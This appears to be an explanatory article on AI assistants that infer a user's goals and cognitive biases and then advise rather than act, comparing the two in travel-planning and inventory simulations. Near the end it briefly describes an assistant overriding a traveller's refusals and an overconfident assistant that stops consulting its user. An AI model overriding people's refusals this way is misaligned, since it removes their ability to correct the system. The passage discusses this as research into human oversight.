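# AI assistants that infer a person's goals and biases before advising, and whether this is safer than autonomous action

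## What an assistant must find out before it can help

Some AI assistants carry out a task in a person's place, while others watch how the person does it, estimate what they want and where their judgement tends to go wrong, and offer advice they can take or ignore. Researchers who study advising assistants draw on machine learning, decision theory and the psychology of judgement, and they claim that a wrong estimate does less harm if the assistant can only advise. The person receiving help is the *decision-maker*, and what they want is the *objective*. Researchers write the objective as a *reward function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the decision-maker wants it. A *bias* is a systematic departure from the choices that would serve the objective best.

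### A day trip

*Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design* (De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski, 2021) uses the running example of a traveller planning a pleasant day in a foreign city. The traveller picks sights from a map, and software works out the shortest round trip through them. A program could pick the sights as well if the traveller could give it a formula for a good day, but hardly anyone can. People mostly find out how many museums are too many, and whether some shopping in between changes the answer, by putting a plan together and looking at it.

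Interviews with real travellers support this. For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) spoke to eight travellers and nine travel agents. One traveller knew roughly which hotels she liked but could not express this in keywords or filters: "I don't know how to tell the system what I want." The AI tools the travellers tried in the summer of 2024 often rushed to an itinerary, whereas the travel agents asked questions first. One agent always asked about memorable past trips, and concluded from a client's story of a dinner in Paris that food mattered to them. Language models still had trouble with this in mid-2026. In *Trip+*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them and found that they favoured feasible but exhausting itineraries that were far from the preferences in the traveller's profile. The fatigue and comfort scores came from language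 models playing the traveller.

Travellers also make mistakes. One travel agent told Sun and colleagues about clients who want to see the Maldives in four days, when the flights alone would use up much of that time. De Peuter and Kaski (2022) modelled a simpler mistake in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*. Their simulated travellers have twelve hours and 100 sights to choose from, but about half of them only consider adding sights within 500 metres of their existing route, so they would overlook a beautiful garden two kilometres away.

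Suppose a traveller has passed over the garden for the third time. She may find gardens boring, or she may not have looked far enough to notice one she would love. If the assistant wrongly concludes that she dislikes gardens, it will stop suggesting them, including the one around the corner. But if she does dislike them and the assistant assumes she just missed this one, it will keep suggesting gardens she doesn't want. The assistant also needs to know how she chooses. If it knows that she loves gardens but not that she ignores distant sights, it will waste suggestions on places she won't consider.

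Outside a simulation, it can be hard even in principle to tell a person's biases from their goals. The AI researcher Owain Evans, interviewed in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), gives the example of someone who has promised to clean the house but cannot resist a last-minute party. Going to the party might be a lapse, or it might show how much the person values living for the moment.

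### Decisions in sequence

To estimate anything from a person's choices, an assistant needs a description of what the person was choosing between. The usual one is a *sequential decision problem*, or Markov decision process. It consists of:

- *states*, the situations that can arise. In the day trip a state is the set of sights now in the plan, so 100 sights allow 2^100 states, about 10^30;
- *actions*, here adding a sight or removing one;
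- *transitions*, the probability of each next state given the present state and action. In the trip these are certain. For a baker deciding how much to bake they are not, because nobody knows how many customers will come;
- *reward*, a score for each step. De Peuter and Kaski use the amount by which a change improves the trip.

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less.

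An action can be worth more than its immediate reward. Adding the Eiffel Tower, as De Peuter and colleagues point out, makes it easy to fit in the Quai Branly Museum next, because the museum is close by. The *Q-value* of an action takes this into account. It is the total reward that the decision-maker can expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing as well as possible from then on:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

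Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in that state. No one can compute this over 10^30 states, so De Peuter and Kaski's simulated traveller looks only three steps ahead.

### Reading a choice backwards

People do not always pick the action with the highest Q-value, so an assistant needs a rule that allows for error. The most common one is the *Boltzmann choice rule*, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β · Q). The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always takes the best action.

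Suppose a museum has a Q-value of 3 and a street market a Q-value of 2. With β = 1, the traveller picks the museum with probability e³ / (e³ + e²), which is 73 percent. With β = 2, the probability is 88 percent. The probability depends only on the gap between the two values multiplied by β. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe this two-option formula as the standard one for training language models on human feedback, where people compare pairs of answers.

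An assistant applies the rule in reverse by *Bayesian updating*. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis about the traveller, multiplies each by how probable that hypothesis made her choice, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, it might start with two equally likely hypotheses, that she values museums one point above markets or that she values markets one point above museums. With β = 1, a single choice of a museum raises the probability of the museum hypothesis from 50 to 73 percent. A second raises it to 88 percent, and a third to 95.

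Estimating a reward function from behaviour in this way is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. The usual assumption in IRL is that the behaviour is optimal apart from some noise in the decisions (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*).

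### Random error and bias

That assumption covers random slips, but not a mistake that a person makes every time. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann model given the commuter's goal treats each day's choice as independent, so on the fifth morning it still predicts route B with high confidence.

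Traffic forecasts show both random error and bias. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) covers forecasts for 208 rail and road projects in 14 countries. Half of the road forecasts missed by more than 20 percent, but about as many were too high as too low. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high, and the average overestimate was 106 percent. Averaging many forecasts would therefore cancel much of the error for roads but leave most of it for rail.

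An assistant that allows only for noise in a person's choices can mistake a bias for a preference. Suppose the traveller prefers museums, but the museum is two kilometres away and the market is on her route. After she chooses the market three times, the assistant puts a 95 percent probability on her preferring markets. Now suppose the assistant also gives even odds that she ignores everything beyond 500 metres. If she does, she would choose the market whatever her taste, so her choices are much weaker evidence of what she prefers. The same three choices now leave a 42 percent probability that she prefers museums and an 83 percent probability that she ignores distant sights. The assistant is no longer confident in the wrong answer, and it would learn a lot about her taste from a choice between a museum and a market that are both on her route.

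In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated behaviour with a range of known biases and then inferred the reward function from it. They found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could give a worse estimate than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Horter and colleagues lower β for comparisons that a language model flags as probably biased, so that suspect judgements count for less. This is only a partial remedy, because a lower β does not capture the direction of the bias.

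The Boltzmann rule is also an odd model of human psychology. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every action and err only in choosing among them. People with limited time and attention make mistakes earlier, while working out the value of each option.

Three biases matter particularly for assistants that advise:

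- *Anchoring on the current plan.* In psychology, anchoring means giving too much weight to a starting point. Horter and colleagues mention the physician who settles on asthma and then discounts signs of heart failure. De Peuter and Kaski use the word for a planner who resists large changes to an existing design, and their 500-metre limit is a crude version of it.
- *Optimism about demand.* De Peuter and Kaski also simulate a manager who decides how much of three products to make. Instead of weighing the whole range of possible sales, the manager plans for a single figure, the average plus θ times the standard deviation. If sales average 40 with a standard deviation of 10, a manager with θ = 0.5 prepares for 45 every time and pays to store what is left over. A negative θ makes a pessimist, who runs out of stock and loses customers.
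- *Confirmation bias.* This is the habit of seeking out and favouring evidence for what one already believes. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* recounts the experiment behind the name. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason gave 29 students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule that had produced them by proposing further triples. The rule was any increasing sequence. Most students guessed something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two, and tested only triples that fitted the guess. Twenty-three got it wrong at the first attempt.

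Anchoring and confirmation bias can look alike because in both cases the person sticks with an early idea. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* separates them by how the doctor handles evidence: an anchored doctor gives the initial cue too much weight, while a doctor with confirmation bias looks for tests and symptoms that support the diagnosis. An assistant might help the anchored doctor by raising a neglected alternative. That may not be enough for a doctor with confirmation bias, who may discount the alternative as soon as it appears.

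### Planning when something is hidden

So far the traveller could see everything that mattered to her decision, but decision-makers often can't. Mathematicians describe such cases as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The decision-maker can't see the true state, only observations that are more likely in some states than in others. The solution is to assign a probability to every possible state, revise these probabilities by Bayesian updating after each action and observation, and use them to choose actions. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the example of a lost phone. Someone with a patchy memory of the last hour may search several unlikely places, and each search is sensible given what they remember, even though their belief about where the phone might be is wrong. An assistant that worked this out could offer a reminder instead of dismissing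 the person as irrational.

An assistant faces a problem of this type itself, because it sees the traveller's choices but not her objective or biases. To infer these from her choices, it needs a *user model*, a formula for how a person with a given objective and given biases would act or respond to advice. It learns nothing about her from advice that every kind of traveller would accept. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant therefore considers both how much each piece of advice is likely to improve the trip and how much her reaction will reveal about her.

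### Advising, acting under correction, acting alone

An assistant can use the same estimate of a traveller in three different roles. When *advising*, it proposes the garden, and the plan changes only if the traveller adds it. When *acting subject to correction*, it adds the garden to the plan, and she can remove it or tell the assistant to stop. When *acting alone*, it arranges the day and she goes on the trip.

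There are also finer scales of autonomy, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles. For present-day AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Advising sits near the operator's end, where the system may suggest an action but does not carry it out until the user approves. At the observer's end, the system acts alone. In the levels between, it acts subject to correction, and the user has steadily less to do. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision separate from ability, so even a very capable system has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

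Researchers disagree about what role an assistant should have, and there are three main positions. De Peuter and Kaski propose AI-advised decision-making, in which the assistant mainly gives advice while it infers the person's objective and biases. They rely on the person to reject bad advice. Researchers who work on *assistance games*, models in which person and assistant share one reward function that only the person knows at the start, let the assistant act, provided that it stays uncertain about that function and so has a reason to accept correction. Others doubt that there is a single hidden objective to infer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), for example, calls for models of the many kinds of reasons on which people act. The disagreement depends on four questions. Can an assistant tell a person's goals from their biases by watching what they do? Do people in fact reject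 bad advice? Does knowledge of someone's biases become a means of manipulating them? Does uncertainty about the objective keep an assistant open to correction?

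## Inferring goals and biases while giving advice

De Peuter and Kaski developed AI-advised decision-making (AIAD) for problems that are new to the decision-maker but of a familiar kind, such as an architect designing a house for a new client. Like the traveller, the architect can't put the goal into a formula, and can't report their own biases because people are mostly unaware of them. Nobody has worked on this house before, so the assistant has no earlier behaviour to learn from. It has to infer both the goal and the biases during the same design process it is trying to help with. De Peuter and Kaski therefore call the problem *zero-shot assistance*, after the machine-learning term for handling a new case without any examples of it.

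Data about other people would not always fill the gap. De Peuter and colleagues accept that someone could train a recommendation system on many travellers' choices, but engineers design too few pedestrian suspension bridges to train one for bridge design. They instead use a model of the user based on research into how people make decisions. In Aalto University's *Next-gen AI designers won’t crush human creativity*, De Peuter says this model "takes the place of big data".

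A zero-shot assistant still has to be given a lot of knowledge in advance. Someone has to describe every possible design, the effect of every change and the range of things a person might want. De Peuter expects this to be worth the effort in drug design, where the same chemistry applies to one drug after another, but not in designing a handbag or a car.

### Advice during the design process

Most design software needs the user to specify a goal before it looks for a solution. If the user describes the goal badly, the program solves the wrong problem, and eliciting a complicated goal can take hundreds of questions. In 2021, De Peuter and colleagues proposed *AI-assisted design*, a framework that infers the goal while searching for a solution. In their day-trip example, the assistant suggests adding or removing one sight. The traveller either accepts or makes a different change, and the assistant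 updates its estimate of what she wants before making another suggestion.

Each suggestion comes with a preview of the new route, its length and its cost. This helps because people often can't predict the result of a change. A traveller may want to visit the Eiffel Tower until she sees how much walking it adds. De Peuter and colleagues also expect good suggestions to make it easier for the assistant to infer a person's goals, since people who work more effectively show more clearly what they want. The framework also lets the assistant ask direct questions, such as "How much are you willing to spend on this day trip?", which takes seconds to answer and rules out many plans.

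### The assistant's own decision problem

AIAD models the traveller's problem as a Markov decision process with states *s*, actions *a*, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) and a reward function. The *reward parameters* ω (omega) determine her reward function, and the *bias parameters* θ (theta) determine how her decisions go wrong. The assistant knows the rest of the problem but not ω or θ, so it starts with a prior probability distribution over each.

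De Peuter and Kaski tested the method on the day trip and on the manager's inventory problem:

| | Day trip | Inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Reward parameters ω | Which of 20 topics interest her; how much admission she will pay | Profit on each product; cost of storage; cost of losing a customer |
| Bias in θ | Whether she ignores sights more than 500 metres from her route | How far the demand forecast lies from the average, in standard deviations |
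| Prior on the bias | 50 percent | Bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5, cut off at −3 and 3 |
| Advice | Add or remove one sight | How much of each product to make |

In the day trip, the value of a plan is an enjoyment score multiplied by a cost score. The enjoyment score is the fraction of the twelve available hours she spends at sights, with the time at each sight weighted by how well its topics match her interests. Three hours at perfectly matched sights give 0.25. The cost score is close to 1 for a cheap trip and falls to 0.5 when total admission reaches her personal limit, so the same three hours would then be worth 0.125.

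The assistant has a decision process of its own, in which the actions are pieces of advice. If it gives advice *a′* in state *s*, the probability that the plan moves to state *s′* is

P(s′ | s, a′; ω, θ) = Σₐ π(a | s, a′; ω, θ) · T(s′ | s, a)

Here π is the user model, which gives the probability that a person with parameters ω and θ takes action *a* after hearing advice *a′*. The sum runs over every action she might take. If the assistant suggests a garden and the user model gives a 60 percent chance that she adds it, the garden enters the plan with probability 60 percent, and her other possible choices share the remaining 40 percent. The advice can affect the plan only through what she does. If the assistant could edit the plan itself, the user model would not apply, and the garden would always be added.

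This is a *generalized hidden parameter Markov decision process*, which Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2020) defined with robots in mind in *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs*. One of their examples is a robot arm that must deliver a package of unknown weight to an unknown place. The weight affects how the arm moves, and the destination determines which movements earn a reward. In AIAD the hidden parameters belong to a person. Her biases and her objective both affect how she responds, but only her objective determines what counts as success for the assistant. The assistant should therefore aim for the plan that best serves her objective, even where her biases would lead her to choose another.

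### How the simulated person responds to advice

The user model has three steps, each of which uses the Boltzmann choice rule.

The traveller first thinks of an action *a* on her own, with probability proportional to p(a) · exp(β₁ · Q̂(a)). Here p(a) accounts for actions she favours out of habit, and Q̂(a) is her estimate of the action's Q-value, which may differ from the true one.

Second, she compares her idea with the advice and switches to the advice with probability

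σ(β₂ · [Q̂(a′) − Q̂(a)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The term in square brackets is the improvement she thinks the advice would bring. If she sees no difference, she switches half the time.

Third, she compares the result with doing nothing, by the same formula, and may leave the plan as it is.

The second step has its own parameter because comparing two options is easier than searching through a hundred. De Peuter and Kaski set β₂ to ten times β₁ in the day trip. Suppose β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 20, and the simulated traveller's own idea is worth 0.50 and the advice 0.55. She switches with a probability of 73 percent. Choosing between the same two options in the first step, she would pick the better one only 52 percent of the time. Advice can help her because she recognises a better option much more reliably than she finds one.

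The formula also determines how often she accepts bad advice. With the same numbers, she accepts 27 percent of advice that looks 0.05 worse than her own idea, but only 2 percent of advice that looks 0.2 worse. The tendency to reject seriously bad advice is therefore an assumption of the user model, so the simulations can't be evidence for it.

### Where the biases enter

De Peuter and Kaski represent biases by giving the simulated person a distorted version of the problem to plan within, rather than by adding a separate error term for each bias. For a traveller with the anchoring bias, distant sights are missing from the list of options. All simulated travellers also misjudge how a new sight would change the route. They imagine it inserted where it would make the widest angle with its neighbours, a rule of thumb that psychologists have observed in people who solve routing puzzles by eye.

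The manager plans with a single figure for average sales, so even a manager with θ = 0 lacks useful information. In most of the simulated businesses, a lost sale cost more than storing an unsold item, so making somewhat more than the average would usually be more profitable. A manager who sees only the average has no reason to do this.

Because Q̂ appears in both formulas, a bias affects how people judge advice as well as what they think of on their own. Suppose a baker expects to sell 45 croissants when sales average 40. If an assistant advises baking 40, the baker will expect to turn five customers away. An assistant that ignored the bias would expect the baker to welcome this advice, and might take a refusal as a sign that the baker cares a great deal about lost customers. An assistant that had inferred the bias would expect the refusal and could suggest 43 instead, a smaller improvement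 that the baker is more likely to accept.

### The museum and the garden

Suppose the assistant is considering three equally likely hypotheses about a traveller: that she likes museums, that she likes gardens, or that she likes gardens but ignores distant sights. She then picks a nearby museum over a distant garden. The probability of this choice is 0.9 for a museum lover and 0.1 for a garden lover. It is also 0.9 for a garden lover who ignores distant sights, because she never considers the garden. Bayesian updating gives the three hypotheses probabilities of 9/19, 1/19 and 9/19. The assistant can nearly rule out an unbiased garden lover, but it can't tell whether the traveller prefers museums or just overlooked the garden.

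The assistant could now suggest a garden close to her route. A museum lover would accept with probability 0.1, and either kind of garden lover with probability 0.9. If she accepts, the probabilities become 1/11, 1/11 and 9/11, and the assistant has good evidence of both her taste and her bias. If she refuses, she is very probably a museum lover.

The assistant could instead suggest the distant garden again. The museum lover would probably refuse because she doesn't want it, and the biased garden lover because it is too far away, so a refusal would leave these two hypotheses equally probable. If she accepts, which is unlikely, all three hypotheses become equally probable again.

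| | Likes museums | Likes gardens | Likes gardens, ignores distant sights |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After she picks the near museum | 47% | 5% | 47% |
| … and accepts a near garden | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| … or refuses a near garden | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| … or refuses the far garden | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| … or accepts the far garden | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Each piece of advice also tests the assistant's hypotheses about the person's goals and biases, and some advice tests them much better than other advice. A person's rejection of advice is informative only if the hypotheses implied different probabilities of rejection.

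If the traveller accepts the near garden, the assistant also has a better idea of how to get her to the distant one. The 500-metre limit is measured from her current route, so every sight she adds brings others within range. If the distant garden is 800 metres away, the assistant can first suggest something she would enjoy halfway there. De Peuter and Kaski noticed a similar effect when they let an assistant add some sights itself. The traveller then refused its first suggestion less often, because the longer route already passed within 500 metres of more places.

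### Keeping track of possible people

With three hypotheses, the assistant can update every probability exactly. In the day trip problem, the traveller may or may not be interested in each of twenty topics, which gives more than a million combinations before counting her price limit. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant therefore uses a *weighted particle filter*, which keeps a sample of 1,024 hypothetical travellers, called *particles*. Each particle has its own interests, price limit and bias, and a weight that the program adjusts by Bayesian updating whenever the real traveller responds to advice. In the inventory problem, the filter has 2,048 particles.

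The program never replaces its particles with new ones. It holds only about a thousand of more than a million combinations, so the traveller's true interests are very unlikely to be among them, and the weight concentrates on whichever particles happen to be closest. De Peuter and Kaski found that the assistant became too confident as a result. In the later part of the simulated trips, it had little uncertainty left, but its estimate of the reward was still well off.

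The assistant did much better on the bias, which it identified with 95 percent accuracy after only two interactions. But this was an easy test. The assistant had to answer a single yes-or-no question, which a coin toss would get right half the time, and the simulated travellers behaved almost exactly as its user model predicted. One difference was that the assistant always assumed a β₁ of 2, while the true value ranged from 1 to 4. A real person could have a bias that the model leaves out, and De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge a proof that observation can't always separate biases from objectives. Within the simulation, travellers did better with this assistant than with one that assumed everybody had the bias or one that assumed nobody did.

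### Choosing the next piece of advice

To decide what to suggest, the assistant runs a large number of imaginary conversations. Its planner is called *Generalized Hidden Parameter Monte Carlo Planning* (GHPMCP). Each simulation goes as follows:

1. The program draws one hypothetical traveller from its current beliefs.
2. It picks a piece of advice to try on her.
3. The user model generates her response. The program changes the imaginary plan accordingly and scores the change by her reward function.
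4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a depth limit, then adds the total reward to the running average for each piece of advice it tried along the way.

The possible sequences of advice and response form a branching tree. At each branching point *h* the program tries the advice with the highest value of

Q(h, a′) + c · √(log N(h) / N(h, a′))

where Q is the average result so far, N(h) is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, and N(h, a′) is the number that tried advice *a′* there. The second term is large for advice that the program has rarely tried, so it keeps checking neglected options while spending most of its effort on promising ones. In the day trip it ran 750,000 simulations and then gave the real traveller the advice with the best average.

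The planner extends one that Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, designed for problems with unknown transition probabilities. The earlier planner draws a hypothesis only once, at the start of each simulation, and never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree. It still takes account of what it will learn, because building the tree updates its beliefs implicitly.

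Suppose that, after the traveller chooses the near museum, 1,900 simulations begin by suggesting the near garden. About 900 of them will involve a museum lover, 100 an unbiased garden lover and 900 a garden lover who ignores distant sights. About 90, 90 and 810 of these travellers, respectively, will accept the suggestion. So in the part of the tree where the traveller has accepted, the three types occur in the proportions 1/11, 1/11 and 9/11, as Bayesian updating requires. The program can work out what to suggest next by averaging over the simulations that reached that part.

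This works only if the program picks its advice without using the identity of the traveller it has drawn, as the proof in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes explicit. If it suggested gardens only to simulated garden lovers, the proportions would be wrong. De Peuter and Kaski changed the original planner to vary the reward function as well from one simulation to the next, so each simulated traveller judges the plan by her own taste.

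Information raises the average because it leads to better suggestions later; the planner has no separate bonus for informative advice. Suppose a sight the traveller likes is worth one point and any other sight is worth nothing, and that she would respond to further nearby museums and gardens with the same probabilities as before. Based on what the assistant knows now, its best next suggestion would be a near garden, with an expected value of 0.47. If it has already tried one near garden, it can follow an acceptance with another garden and a refusal with a museum, which raises the expected value of that next suggestion to 0.81. Trying the distant garden first leaves the value at 0.47, because a near garden is still the best next suggestion whatever she answers.

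Other planning methods would have left this out or handled it poorly. Perez and colleagues used a planning method that does not account for how informative an action is. Thompson sampling, another common approach, draws one hypothesis and acts as if it were true. De Peuter and Kaski rejected it because the resulting behaviour varies too much from one draw to the next.

Guez and colleagues proved that, with enough simulations, their planner comes arbitrarily close to the best strategy given its beliefs. The proof assumes that the search continues until any further reward is negligible, but De Peuter and Kaski's day-trip planner looks only two suggestions ahead and counts any later reward as zero. Information therefore adds value to its plan only if it will improve the next suggestion. Their planner for the inventory problem looks four suggestions ahead.

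Even with this short search, a simulated day trip took about ten hours of processor time on average, or some 20 minutes per suggestion if the traveller made 30 changes. Much of that time goes to the user model, which has to compute what each hypothetical person would think of each option. The Research Council of Finland has since given Kaski a grant for 2024 to 2026 to develop assistants that respond in real time, with drug design as the main application, according to Forskning.fi's *Real-time AI-assistance with computationally rational user models*.

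### Does planning to learn make a difference?

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, used a small task to isolate the benefit of planning proposals to learn what a user wants. A simulated user prefers one of two goals, and the assistant may make two proposals. Each goal is worth 5 points if the user prefers it and 4 if not, so proposing a goal immediately is attractive but reveals little about which one the user prefers. An intermediate stop on the way to each goal is worth 1 point if the user prefers that goal and −3 if not. Few users would accept a stop on the way to the goal they don't prefer, so their response to a proposed stop reveals their preference.

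A planner that expected its beliefs to change as it learned proposed a stop first in all 200 runs, and the user reached the preferred goal in 81.5 percent of them. A second planner looked just as far ahead but assumed that its beliefs would stay the same. It never proposed a stop, and its users reached the preferred goal 55.5 percent of the time. Looking ahead therefore helped little unless the planner also expected to learn. The first planner scored only modestly higher, 4.73 points against 4.54, because the wrong goal was almost as good as the right one, and asking first helps most when a wrong guess would lead to a much worse result.

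The same paper proves that the most informative proposal can be one that the user will probably refuse. In the proof, an assistant is trying to learn how hard a person finds it to evaluate large changes. The response to a tiny change reveals nothing about this because everyone can judge one, and the response to an enormous change reveals little because nearly everyone refuses it. The most informative proposal is somewhere in between, and under the conditions of the proof, the user is always more likely to refuse it than accept it. An assistant that tried only to maximise its acceptance rate would never make that proposal.

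### Matching the help to the limitation

All the advice in De Peuter and Kaski's experiments took the form "have you considered doing this?". Their framework allows other kinds, which work better for some limitations. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu and colleagues simulated people with imperfect memories in a small maze. The person must look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to the end of a corridor where the same object marks the exit. At every step, they have a probability θ of forgetting what they saw.

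The assistant sees the person's movements but not their memory, which changes as they walk. Zhu and colleagues therefore used one particle filter inside another. For each possible value of θ, the program keeps a set of guesses about what the person currently remembers and checks which combinations of θ and memory best predict the next move. People with different memories often move in the same way, and in one run both θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6 remained plausible for a while. On average, though, the program's error had fallen by 90 percent after 45 steps.

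The assistant could then do nothing, remind the person of what they had seen for a small penalty, or tell them which way to go for a larger one. It learned to mostly leave people with good memories alone and to give reminders to the moderately forgetful. When θ was 0.9 or more, it mostly gave directions, since the person would forget a reminder almost at once. Its task was easier in one respect than that of De Peuter and Kaski's assistant, because it knew where the person wanted to go and had to infer only what was stopping them.

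### People who change

AIAD assumes that a person with a given objective and given biases always responds to advice according to the same formula. This assumption makes the planning feasible. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, show that a problem with two decision-makers becomes much simpler if the assistant knows how the user behaves, because it can then treat the user as part of the environment. But users may adapt to an assistant, and then the environment changes while the assistant is learning about it. A traveller might notice that the assistant stops suggesting gardens whenever she refuses one. She might then accept a garden she doesn't much like, just so that the suggestions continue, and the assistant would conclude that she likes that type of garden.

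Her goals may change as well. De Peuter and colleagues noted that designers develop their goals as they work, and criticised question-based methods for assuming that preferences stay fixed. Yet in AIAD the reward parameters are fixed for the whole trip. Such a reward function can describe someone who enjoys the first museum more than the fourth, because the number of museums is part of the plan, but not someone who starts out wanting museums and discovers halfway through that she would rather sit in a park. When she begins to refuse museums, the assistant can only treat her refusals as random errors or conclude that she never liked museums much.

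## The case that advising is safer than acting

Suppose an assistant has wrongly concluded that the traveller loves museums. If it plans her day, she will spend it in museums, but if it only gives advice, she can turn down the museums it suggests. De Peuter and Kaski call this ability to refuse "a minimum requirement in applications where safety is a concern". They see advice as a promising answer to the value alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Their argument contains four claims, each of which could be true without the others.

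The central claim is that people will refuse bad advice. If they do, an assistant that misjudges their goals takes up a moment of their attention but doesn't change their plan.

De Peuter and Kaski also argue that, given the same uncertainty, an assistant that acts must be more cautious than one that advises, because it can't rely on the person to stop a bad decision. For example, a boat tour might add 0.3 to the value of a trip if the traveller likes boats and subtract 0.3 if she doesn't. If the chance that she likes boats is one in ten, an assistant that books the tour lowers the trip's value by 0.24 on average. An assistant that suggests the tour raises it by 0.03 on average, provided she accepts only when she would enjoy it.

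Advice also leaves the person in control. The traveller makes every change to the plan herself, and she may value that even when software would choose better. Lastly, De Peuter and Kaski argue that an adviser has to be understandable, because it must convince the person before anything happens.

### Advice against automation

To test AIAD, De Peuter and Kaski ran it on the day trip and the inventory problem against several alternatives:

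- *No assistance.* The person works alone.
- *IRL, then automation.* The program watches the person work alone for a number of steps, infers their goals and biases, and then takes over for good. In the day trip it goes back to an empty plan before it starts.
- *Preference learning, then automation.* The program asks the traveller to choose between pairs of complete day trips, picking the pairs from which it expects to learn most, and then plans the trip by itself. De Peuter and Kaski left this out of the inventory problem, because a manager can't put the business on hold to answer questions.
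- *Partial automation.* The program acts by default, but it can hand a single step back to the person and learn from what they do. It never gives advice. De Peuter and Kaski use it to represent assistance games.

They also tested a combined version, *AIAD + automation*, in which the assistant can either give advice or make a change itself.

They ran the day-trip experiment 75 times, each time with a new traveller and a new set of sights. They scored each plan by its value after a given number of interactions, up to 30. An interaction was a change the traveller made or a question she answered. The assistant's changes did not count, since editing a plan on a computer takes almost no effort.

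AIAD did significantly better than every baseline from 18 interactions onward. Before that it was at a disadvantage because the plan starts empty and the traveller has to add each sight herself, while an automated planner can fill the day at once. AIAD + automation outperformed all the baselines from 8 interactions onward.

Inferring the anchoring bias, instead of assuming that everyone or no one had it, made a significant difference only after 11 interactions. At first, the best suggestions were nearby sights whether or not the traveller was biased, so the bias began to matter only once she had added the good sights close to her route.

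The inventory experiment had 20 runs of 50 steps each. The right-hand column below is scaled so that the unassisted manager is at zero and a program that acts with full knowledge of the true reward function is at 100 percent.

| Method | Average total reward | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Automation that knows the true reward function | 187.6 | 100% |
| AIAD | 185.5 | 97% |
| AIAD + automation | 175.0 | 80% |
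| IRL, then automation | 165.6 | 66% |
| Partial automation | 163.1 | 62% |
| No assistance | 123.7 | 0% |

The figure for IRL is its best result, from taking over after ten steps. Modelling biases accounts for only part of AIAD's lead over IRL. An advising assistant that assumed the manager was unbiased scored 175.5, which keeps about half of the lead. Assuming that every manager was a pessimist gave 173.3, and assuming an optimist gave 179.9.

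The manager had to make all 50 decisions for AIAD to reach its score. For a manager who wanted to spend very little effort, the best option was a program that ran the business from the start on its prior assumptions, without consulting the manager. From 19 interactions onward, AIAD + automation was the best method, and plain AIAD did better only at 50.

Partial automation is a weak baseline here. In the inventory problem it never handed a step back to the manager, so it learned nothing about what the manager wanted. AIAD's 22-point lead over it therefore reflects both learning about the person and leaving decisions to them, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

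### What automation adds and what it gives up

De Peuter and Kaski conclude that advice combined with automation outperforms advice alone "at the cost of losing some safety guarantees". The day-trip results support this, as do the inventory results for a manager who takes part in some of the decisions. Over the whole inventory run, however, adding automation lowered the score by more than ten points.

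The drop is surprising because the combined assistant could have left its extra power unused. With accurate beliefs and perfect planning, an additional option can't make the expected result worse. Most likely, the assistant's estimates were off or it did not look far enough ahead, and its mistakes now affected the business directly, without first going to a manager who might have refused them. De Peuter and Kaski do not explain the drop, but it is what we would expect if their safety argument is right.

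In the day trip experiment, automation helped biased travellers because the assistant could add distant sights that they would have refused. De Peuter and Kaski repeated the experiment 50 times with travellers who had no anchoring bias. AIAD then beat the baselines from 9 interactions instead of 18, and letting the assistant edit the plan brought no significant further advantage. In these simulations, overriding the biased traveller's refusal was good for her, since she would have loved the gardens she refused. But an assistant that was wrong about her taste would override her refusal just as easily, which should worry anyone who relies on refusal as a safeguard.

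With AIAD + automation, the assistant decides at each turn whether to advise or to make a change, and the traveller can't interrupt it if it does badly. How much she loses depends on whether she can undo the result. She can remove a sight from the plan before the day begins, so this is close to letting the assistant act subject to her correction, except that the assistant decides when she gets a turn. Being unable to interrupt matters more for a baker, who can't undo a batch of croissants once it is baked.

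De Peuter and Kaski point out that the assistant can use its uncertainty to decide when to ask and when to act. But the assistant in the day trip task became overconfident, and an overconfident assistant will stop asking too soon.

### How much the refusals explain

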